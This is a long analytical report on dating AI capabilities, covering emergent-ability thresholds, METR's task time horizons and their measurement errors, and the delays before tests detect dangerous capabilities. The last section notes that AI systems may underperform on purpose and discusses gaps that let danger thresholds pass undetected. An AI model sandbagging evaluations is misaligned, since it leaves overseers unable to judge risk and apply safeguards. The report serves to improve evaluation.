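Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argued in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that real thresholds exist. They compared models by *training loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. It is the average, across tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of 11%. Small models trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as larger models trained on less, and Du and colleagues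 found that models with equal loss scored about equally on tests.

Three language models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, were tested repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the beginning as loss fell. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. Two of the four were multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, and the other two were English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. Another 28 smaller models, each trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on the same four tests.

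When Du and colleagues rescored the two examinations with continuous measures, the average probability that a model gave to the correct option also stayed at chance level until the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this did not reflect an ability to answer the questions. Their version of the score adds up the squared errors over all four options. A model that always puts full confidence in a random option averages 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Moving from the first to the second halves the error, although neither does better than guessing. Before the threshold, the models scored no better than 0.75.

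This weakens the evidence from LaMDA, because a smooth improvement in the Brier score could partly reflect a model becoming less overconfident. Results on MMLU and C-Eval cannot show whether that happened on the LaMDA tasks.

Scoring alone also does not easily explain the shared threshold, since an examination answer is a single letter and a word problem takes several steps. But Du and colleagues used the continuous scores only on the examinations. They counted exact answers on the word problems, so the flat stretch there could still come from p^L. The examination scores could also look flat despite an improvement of half a percentage point, because the standard error of a guessing model's score on 10,000 four-option questions is 0.4 points.

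If the threshold is real, these abilities have a starting point that doesn't depend on a chosen level, like the series in Vogt and Dette's work that stays constant and then changes. The figure of 2.2 applies only to these models, because loss also depends on the training text and how developers divide it into tokens. Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so the finding is better evidence that improvement starts suddenly than that full ability arrives suddenly.

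### Different results from identical training

Developers usually train one model of each size. A number called a *seed* determines the model's random starting parameters and other random choices in training, such as the order of the data. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many models that differed only in their seeds.

In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of models that had learned to handle longer numbers and one of models that had not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. For some seeds, performance improved almost in a straight line as size increased, while for others it jumped.

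A hypothetical case shows how this produces a jump. Suppose training either fails completely or produces a model that scores 90%, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score over many seeds rises evenly, from 9% to 27%, 45%, 63% and 81%. A developer who trains one model per size might see 0%, 0%, 90%, 90% and 90%. The size at which the ability first appears depends largely on luck, with a 10% chance that it is the first size, 27% the second, 32% the third, 22% the fourth and 9% the fifth.

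All-or-nothing scoring could have produced the two clusters, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous score. They took the model's worst loss on any single token in each answer and averaged it over the test, and the clusters remained. Two clusters first appeared quite suddenly, in models with three layers or two attention heads per layer (attention heads relate tokens to one another). Most models failed at that size, and the typical result jumped only at larger sizes. A single run per size would therefore usually put the threshold too high.

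The evidence from larger models is less direct, because training hundreds of them from scratch would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues took two existing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced some of their final components with random values, and trained them further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's scores split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or more, while the larger model always scored around or above 25%. The split also appeared when results were measured with a continuous loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001).

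Models that scored near 0% on a four-option test did worse than guessing because they had not learned to reply with a valid option. The two groups therefore differed mainly in whether they had learned the answer format, and many models in the better group knew little of the subject matter. The threshold that Du and colleagues found on examinations might also mark the point at which models learn how to answer multiple-choice questions. That would be a real change in the models, but a poor guide to when they began to know history or law.

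### Where the dispute stood in 2026

Alpay and Alakkad (2026) made the scoring argument more precise. In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, they prove that a jump in a score with a cutoff does not imply a jump in the model's underlying confidence. They also show that requiring k fields to be correct together multiplies the model size needed to cross the cutoff by k^(1/α), where α is the rate at which errors shrink with size. This is the same relation as L^(1/a) in Schaeffer's power law. When they tested current models, the exact score on multi-field answers stayed near zero until one model crossed the cutoff, while a partial-credit score rose smoothly.

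The theorem shows that a sudden jump in a model's score is not enough to infer a sudden change in the model. It does not show that every jump is an artefact, and Alpay and Alakkad don't claim that it does. To show that a jump is real, a researcher needs a continuous score, enough questions to measure small values of it, and several training runs at each model size.

No study has yet combined all three on a large model trained from scratch. Zhao and colleagues come closest, but they used small models or partly reset ones. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a sudden change during the training of a single 3.6-million-parameter model that wrote text letter by letter. One measure was the number of correctly spelled words. A word is correct only if all its letters are, so this count could rise abruptly even if the model improved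 gradually at predicting letters.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of new abilities as contested. The scoring method and small tests explain the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic well, and a score of zero is weak evidence that an ability is absent. But some thresholds remain even with smooth scores, and Schaeffer and colleagues themselves accept that some abilities may appear abruptly while others only seem to.

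The answer also depends on what the reader wants to date. If a program or recipe that is nine-tenths correct is useless, the all-or-nothing score measures what matters, and usefulness does rise steeply. The underlying gradual improvement is still a useful warning. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no research on whether people's judgments of a model's answers have such a threshold.

### A jump across sizes is not a jump in time

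The graphs in this dispute have model size, training compute or training loss on the horizontal axis, not dates. To turn a size into a date, a reader has to know when developers built models of that size.

Scores that rise smoothly with model size can still jump over time. A model that gets each part right half the time gets 0.1% of ten-part answers right. Under the power law with a = 0.5, a model 10 times as large gets 11% right, and one 100 times as large gets 50%. If a developer releases the smallest model and then the largest, with nothing in between, the best available score rises from 0.1% to 50% on the day the largest is released.

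One example is the Word in Context test, in which a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, published in 2020, did no better than chance at its full size of 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the design might be at fault and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. In 2022 Google's PaLM succeeded with the same general design, 540 billion parameters and about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3. The recorded date of 2022 reflects when someone trained a large enough model, and a developer with enough money might have found the ability earlier.

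Conversely, if an ability appears abruptly once models reach a certain size, but many developers reach that size in different years, the share of available models with the ability rises gradually.

The model size needed for an ability also changes over time. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA (137 billion parameters) and GPT-3 (175 billion) performed near chance, but a smaller PaLM model (62 billion) did not. Better training data may be one reason. At first, training models to follow written instructions seemed to help only at 68 billion parameters or more, but other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. Du and colleagues point out that Meta's LLaMA beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU with 13 billion parameters and less compute.

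Growth in model size and decline in the size an ability requires both shorten the wait for that ability. Suppose an ability needs a model 100 times as large as today's largest, which is 6.6 doublings. If the largest model doubles in size every 6 months, the ability arrives after about 40 months. If the required size also halves every 12 months, the gap closes by a quarter of a doubling each month instead of a sixth, and the ability arrives after about 27 months. A forecaster who knew today's size threshold exactly but treated it as fixed would predict a date more than a year too late.

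A model's release date is only one possible date for the onset of an ability. The developer may have finished training the model months earlier, and better elicitation may later reveal an ability the model had all along.

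## Task time horizons and the limits of the test suite, 2025–2026

A test whose questions are all about equally hard can date an ability only over a short period, because early models score close to zero and within a few years new ones score close to 100%. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, published a method meant to avoid both limits by giving models tasks that take people anywhere from one second to more than a day. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls the resulting chart the most famous in AI.

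### From human working times to a trend

To estimate how long each task takes a person, METR times skilled professionals on it and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed (for two times, the square root of their product). Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks had no usable times, so METR used an expert's estimate for those.

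An AI agent, which is a language model with tools and a program that lets it work through many steps, then attempts each task several times. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a separate logistic curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives p = 1/2, so h is the model's *50% time horizon*. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they can complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for two hours. METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

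A 50% success rate mostly reflects which tasks a model can do. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The chart can only show that a threshold was crossed between two releases. Lee puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, twice the figure for the previous leader, released two months earlier. The best measured horizon therefore passed 8 hours at some point in those two months, the kind of interval Turnbull's method handles. METR also warns that it doesn't test every notable model, so an untested model may have passed 8 hours earlier.

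The suite can measure models as early as GPT-2, from 2019, because it includes very short tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes 66 single-step tasks in the suite that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. Suppose one model has a horizon of 2 seconds and another has a horizon of 0.2 seconds, both with a β of 0.585. They would succeed on 1.2% and 0.3% of one-hour tasks, and a tester would probably record zero for both. On two-second tasks, they would score 50% and 21%.

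Measurements of the shortest horizons are still rough. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main developers, writes in a note for METR that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 or 3 seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six years later, had a horizon of about an hour. Based on these two models alone, the doubling time is 5.6 months if GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds and 7.0 months if it was 3 seconds. A trend line fitted to all the models changes less, because the other data points stay the same.

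### A stricter success rate means a later date

On the original suite, METR measured a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The ratio is 10.7, or 3.4 doublings. If horizons double every four months and the slope of the curve relating success rate to task length stays the same, a model would reach 4 hours 49 minutes at 80% success about 14 months after one reached it at 50%.

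If h is the time horizon at a 50% success rate, the horizon at any success rate s is h × (1/s − 1)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.5, β is about 0.585.

| Success rate demanded | Horizon on the fitted curve | Date of reaching a given length, compared with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52 hours | 14 months earlier |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | – |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 14 months later |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 22 months later |

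The rows are not independent measurements. Kwa points out that two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, so better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. He thinks a 99% horizon can't be measured without about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths. If 2% of those tasks were faulty, even a perfect model would score 98% and seem to have a 99% horizon of zero.

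The meaning of "80% success" is also unclear. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of success on one task and a 40% chance on another of the same length. The logistic curve gives 85% for a task midway between them in difficulty, but the average for the two tasks is 69%. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, calculated the 80% horizon both ways. For the latest model in the comparison, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, it was about 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty and 5 minutes when success was averaged over tasks of varying difficulty. METR's own figure was 42 minutes.

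Moss concluded that METR had overstated 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten. METR staff replied that their curve already reflects the spread in difficulty because it is fitted to every task of a given length. A statistician who works with METR had used Moss's definition in another model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. The two estimates, 5 and 110 minutes, are 4.5 doublings apart, so the choice of method can move the date at which AI reaches a given 80% horizon by a year and a half.

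A shallow curve does not show how an agent's reliability changes during a task. If an agent had the same chance of failure in every minute of human work, its 50% horizon would be only 3.1 times its 80% horizon. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce a curve as shallow as Claude Opus 4.5's. Tasks on which the failure rate rises or falls as the work goes on can also produce such a curve.

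Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which requiring success on all four of four runs of the same task shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.4. The factor would be 17 if every run were an independent draw from the Opus 4.5 curve. A user may therefore have to wait about five months for an agent to repeat its success on a task it can already do, and has to wait much longer for it to succeed on most tasks of that length.

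Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. Kwa reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If both double every four months, horizons for visual computer use reach any given length about two years later.

### Near the top of the suite

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most tasks behind the original time-horizon calculation took people 8 hours or less. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. The upper limit of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon then fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

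Newer models soon exceeded the range that the enlarged suite could measure reliably. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30. METR needs a model to fail enough tasks before it can estimate the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. It estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and in May 2026 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. For Claude Opus 4.6, Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours, which equals about 15 months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

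An estimate of "at least 16 hours" is censored data, and an analyst who enters it as exactly 16 would make recent growth look too slow. But estimates near the top of the test suite's range can also be too high, as Alexander Barry showed for METR in March 2026. When he changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changes improved its results.

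The cause is the shape of the logistic curve. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make it fit badly. The best fit is then a shallower curve, which falls to 50% at a longer task length, and the suite has too few very long tasks to counteract this. Removing the failures made the curve steeper and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

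Until 3 March 2026, METR's program contained an error with a similar effect. The program subtracted a penalty proportional to β² when fitting the curves (*regularisation*), which made them all slightly too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so it probably made growth look faster than it was. Correcting the error reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. At a four-month doubling time, a 20% cut delays the crossing of a given horizon by less than six weeks.

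Barry then tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. He also tested how well each method predicted results on groups of related tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted these results best.

The choice of tasks affects the estimated horizon more than the choice of curve. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and Barry thinks the high scores are genuine.

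### Errors in the human times

Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The lengths of long tasks depend most on estimates, since people had completed timed attempts at only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more.

When experts estimate how long tasks take, the tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than their estimates. Suppose ten tasks all take 8 hours, but the estimates range from 2 to 32 hours. The tasks listed at 32 hours have the largest overestimates. A model that can do 8-hour tasks will pass them and seem to have a much longer time horizon than it has.

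Barry estimated this effect in two ways. Capping every recorded task length at 8 hours reduced recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. He also used SIMEX, which adds more noise to the task lengths and extrapolates from the resulting change in the horizon back to zero noise. This gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks alone, compared with the published 12 hours. At the original seven-month doubling time, the horizon would take about 15 months to grow from 5 hours 20 minutes to 24 hours, but seven months to grow from 12 hours. Barry considers anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction possible. The noise made little difference to 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, so it may have exaggerated recent growth more than earlier growth.

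Timing only the people who succeed biases estimated task lengths in the other direction, shortening them. Suppose two people finish a task in 4 and 9 hours and a third gives up after 12. METR's rule takes the geometric mean of the first two times, which is 6 hours, and drops the third person's censored time. If that person would have needed at least 12 hours, the mean of all three is at least 7.6 hours. Kwa defends the rule on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, but agrees that counting failures as minimum times would increase the estimates.

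In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. With a four-month doubling time, models would have reached each horizon roughly six to ten weeks earlier than METR's dates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the lengths by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope.

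An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. That would make long tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised a related concern about the untimed long tasks. Lee's figures rise from 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 six months later, a doubling time of three months. If tasks near the top of the scale take half as long as METR estimates, the second figure would be 6 hours and the doubling time six months.

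### Did progress speed up after 2023?

The estimated doubling time depends partly on where the fitted line begins. The table gives the estimates that METR published in January 2026, before it corrected the regularisation error.

| Models included | Original suite | Enlarged suite | Growth per year, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
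| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

If horizons had grown at a steady rate, all three windows would give about the same doubling time. The shorter times in later windows suggest that growth sped up, but the most recent window has the fewest models. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR had already noted a possible 2024 acceleration in its original report, when the evidence came from only six models.

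The new suite, which replaced some tasks and added others, lowered the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The change also shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, though the two fits used slightly different sets of models. The longer trend, which starts in 2019, still uses the original suite for models before GPT-4, so it combines results from both suites.

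Forecasts differ widely depending on which of these windows the forecaster uses. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a METR researcher, describes a forecast made in late 2025, when the best measured horizon was about 5 hours. Extrapolating from 5 hours with the three doubling times on the enlarged suite gives about 21, 42 or 116 hours by the end of 2026. The researcher's median forecast was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within two and a half months.

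Moss asked whether the data could distinguish steady exponential growth from other shapes. He placed models on a scale of ability and fitted four curves to the rise in ability over time. On that scale, a straight line means the horizon grows exponentially. All four curves fitted the data from the enlarged suite about equally well.

| Shape of the ability trend | Predicted date of a one-month horizon at 50% success | 95% interval |
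|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never reached | – |

The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). Moss treated the human times as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger. Adding older models produced a visible kink that a single smooth curve fit poorly. The data therefore support faster growth since about 2024 than before, but they can't show whether growth has kept accelerating since then.

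The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all models. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so it takes much less improvement to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line, mainly for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

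Lee gives GPT-4 a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024. Much of that tenfold increase was across the flat stretch. But Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these abilities nearly matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's chart is therefore close to a steady scale of ability, and the flat stretch alone does not explain the acceleration on it. If METR adds longer tasks, new flat or steep stretches may appear above 30 hours.

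### Putting many tests on one scale

Moss, Nguyen and Fithian estimated abilities on a *latent scale*, an unobserved measure that test results reflect. Such a scale can also connect separate benchmarks, as in this hypothetical example.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on an easy test | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Score on a hard test | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Latent ability | 0 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

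In the simplest version of the model, the chance of success depends on the difference between a model's ability and a test's difficulty:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = ability − difficulty

If the easy test has a difficulty of 0, model X's score gives it an ability of 0 and model Y's score gives it 2.2. Model Y scores 50% on the hard test, so that test has a difficulty of 2.2. Model Z scores 90% on the hard test, which gives it an ability of 4.4. Someone with only the easy test would see progress almost stop after Y, but the two tests together show that progress continued at the same pace. This result depends on having models that score well away from 0% and 100% on both tests, because those models link the two scales.

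Epoch AI, a research institute, uses a model of this family for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, so no single test has to be both easy enough for old models and hard enough for new ones. However, the index has no natural unit, as Nguyen and Fithian note, so a ten-point gain does not translate directly into hours or tasks.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch dated an acceleration to April 2024. After that month, the best score on its index rose by about 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before. This supports METR's result, because the index draws on many kinds of test and does not depend on human task times. The two results are not fully independent, since they measure many of the same models. The exact month is also less certain, because a fit with one sharp bend would produce a single date even if growth had sped up gradually over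 a year.

Data from Anthropic show a second possible acceleration. METR examined the company's internal research for 11 weeks and published its report on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's wider range for the overall speed-up as 1.3 to 3.

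Three unreleased models were important to this finding. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts that someone looking only at released models could see one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. A public record that leaves out finished but unreleased models is right-truncated, much like a disease register that lacks cases not yet reported. Correcting this requires dating every model by the same event. If an analyst dated old models by their release and new ones by the end of their training, the trend line would steepen at its recent end even if the rate of progress were constant.

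The change in OpenAI's figures is smaller. The Russian outlet iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's estimate for the best models since late 2024 was 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, and the two figures cover different models and periods, so they are weak evidence of a second acceleration across the industry.

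### Longer tasks and everyday research

METR published a capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, on 20 November 2026. It added far longer and more open-ended tasks than those in the earlier suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. This doubling time is about 110 days, between the 131 and 89 days in the January table. If these second-hand figures are right, the fast trend since 2024 had continued well past the old 16-hour limit.

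Some of the new tasks also have floor effects. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. As with the arithmetic tests of 2022, a score of zero does not show how close the models came to succeeding.

Success rates on real work provide another check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. The last two rows of the table below come from drawing a METR-style curve through each month's two success rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

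| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon is much shorter than a working week, but it doubled in about five months. The 80% horizon rose by less than a third in seven months, because the curve became shallower. These figures are rough, since each curve is drawn through only two points and the 80% values lie far below the shortest tasks in the table. They still show that the results depend heavily on whether the slope is assumed to be fixed, because with a fixed slope both horizons would have grown at the same rate.

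Ramez Naam's essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's data that 80% time horizons on real research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than projections of METR's chart imply. He attributes the gap to benchmarks that favour tidy tasks with a clear right answer. But OpenAI warned, according to iXBT, that its researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If the later tasks were harder, the success rates understate how much the agents improved.

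## How late tests detect a dangerous capability, 2024–2026

AI developers and governments test new models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Several developers set a *danger threshold* and promise stricter safeguards once a model reaches it. If their tests detect this late, people may use the model for months without those safeguards.

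### The highest level that any test has shown

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, mathematically model the delay in detecting dangerous capabilities. They assume that danger lies on a single scale, that each test looks for a particular level of it, and that a test never detects a level above an AI system's true one. The estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. Because these assumptions rule out false alarms, the estimate is a lower bound on the true level.

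The chance of a good estimate depends on the *test sensitivity* r. In a thin slice of the scale with width du, the chance that a test reveals the ability is r(u)du, so the chance that none does is 1 − r(u)du. Multiplying over all the slices between a level ŷ and the true level gives the probability that the estimate is no higher than ŷ:

F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to the true level

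Suppose the danger threshold is 5, the true level is 5.5 and r is 2 everywhere. The integral of r from 5 to 5.5 is 1, so the tests have an e⁻¹, or 37%, chance of missing the crossing and a 63% chance of detecting it. The chance of detection rises to 86% at a true level of 6 and 95% at 6.5.

With constant sensitivity, the average estimate soon settles 1/r below the true level, or half a level here. If danger rises by one level per period, the tests detect the crossing half a period late on average. A constant shortfall, like a fixed reporting delay, doesn't change the apparent growth rate.

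### What gaps in testing do

If testers have no tests for levels between 5 and 6, they cannot detect that a system has passed level 5 until it passes level 6, however many tests they have below 5. Rerunning old tests doesn't help in the main version of the model, because a test that misses an ability once will keep missing it. Testers can detect the ability only with new tests or tests for higher levels.

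Weak testing at high levels also makes growth look too slow. In one scenario, sensitivity is 2 up to level 6 and 0.1 above it. As the true level rises from 6 to 10, the average estimate rises only from 5.5 to 6.4, so progress seems to almost stop. If testers then built equally sensitive tests for the higher levels, the estimate would jump to about 9.5, and a reader might think the system had suddenly improved.

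Bova and colleagues give several reasons to expect such weak spots. Tests for severe dangers may take longer to build, competition leaves companies less time for testing, and AI systems may underperform on purpose. The shortfall grows over time if testers spend a limited budget only on levels close to the current estimate, but if they test only around the danger threshold, they cannot see a system approaching it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between the two.

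The researchers do not estimate r for any real test. They considered evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, but found it hard to convert the published results into sensitivities. Their numbers therefore illustrate how a lag arises but do not measure how long actual lags are.

### A simulation with limited budgets

Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, based a simulation on METR's data. The simulation projects time horizons every three months from 2025 to 2030, assuming that they double about every seven months and that every model's success curve has the same slope. It sets the danger threshold at a 50% time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, which is about 12 days without a break, or seven 40-hour working weeks.

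A full set of tests ranges from tasks a model passes 90% of the time to tasks it passes 10% of the time. Bova estimated from METR's data that doubling a task's length doubles the cost of running it, so the longest tasks take up most of the budget. When the budget can't cover the full set, the simulated tester drops the hardest tasks first.

Bova compared two ways of scoring the results. METR's method fits a logistic curve and reads the time horizon off it. The other method adds up success rates, weighting harder tasks more, and compares the total with what a model exactly at the danger threshold would score on the full set of tasks. On a reduced budget, the weighted score detected the threshold crossing late or not at all, while the logistic estimate had no such lag.

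A test that leaves out the hardest tasks can detect a dangerous capability late or not at all. Suppose a test has four levels of difficulty, weighted 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model at the danger threshold passes 90%, 70%, 40% and 10% of the tasks at those levels. Its weighted score is 3.9. Without the hardest level, the same model scores 3.5, so it has to improve further to reach 3.9 and be detected. Without the two hardest levels, the maximum score is 3, so no model can reach 3.9.

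A logistic fit loses much less. With a success curve as shallow as Claude Opus 4.5's, a tenth of the full budget would still cover tasks up to about four times the model's time horizon. The tester would then have results on both sides of the 50% level, which are needed for the estimate.

The comparison still favours the logistic estimate, because Bova generated the data from logistic curves. Real results follow such curves less closely, and careless failures on very short tasks inflated METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate, although an estimate that is right on average will sometimes pass the danger threshold too early.

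The simulation could hardly have shown a long lag either. A model with a one-hour horizon in early 2025 is 8.2 doublings below the danger threshold. At seven months per doubling, the crossing would come near the end of 2029, at most about a year before the simulation ends. Bova also excluded runs that missed the crossing when calculating the median lag.

### Lags calculated only from detected cases

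The 2024 model shows how misleading such a lag can be. In the table below, the danger threshold is 5, the scale ends at 10 and danger rises by one level per period. The last column counts each miss as a lag of five periods, the shortest lag possible.

| Test sensitivity | Crossings missed | Average lag of detected crossings | Average lag with misses counted as 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | almost 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
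| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 throughout | 8% | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.27 | 2.79 |

When sensitivity above level 6 falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the tests miss five times as many crossings, but the average lag of those they detect gets shorter. This is because the tests now miss many crossings they would have detected late, and the average excludes misses. Bova and colleagues note in a footnote that the shorter lag comes with more misses.

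Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026), in *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*, study programs that raise an alarm when a stream of data changes, for instance when a phone's motion shows that its owner has begun to jog. The usual average delay leaves out every recording that ends before the alarm. Miyagawa and Ebihara correct this by keeping these recordings as censored data and applying the Kaplan–Meier method, which gives a curve of the share of changes still undetected after each length of time. The average delay is the area under this curve.

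Suppose AI systems cross five danger thresholds. Tests detect three of the crossings after 2, 4 and 10 months. The other two are still undetected when observation ends, one after 6 months and the other after 12. The average delay for the three detected crossings is 5.3 months. By the Kaplan–Meier method, the undetected share falls to 80% at month 2, 60% at month 4 and 30% at month 10, and the area under the curve up to month 12 is 7.8 months. The real average is longer, because the remaining 30% would take more than a year to detect.

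Miyagawa and Ebihara prove that stopping too early also makes their estimate too low, but by no more than it lowers the usual estimate. They also tested six detectors on 51,326 recordings of phone movements. For detectors that often raised no alarm, the usual estimates became erratic, while theirs stayed steadier.

Like any Kaplan–Meier estimate, this one would be biased if testers gave up early on tests that seemed unlikely to find anything. It also requires the true date of each change. Those dates are known in Bova's simulation, so the method could be applied there directly. For a real AI capability, an analyst has at best the interval between the last test that did not find it and the first that did.

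### Computing budgets and re-dating

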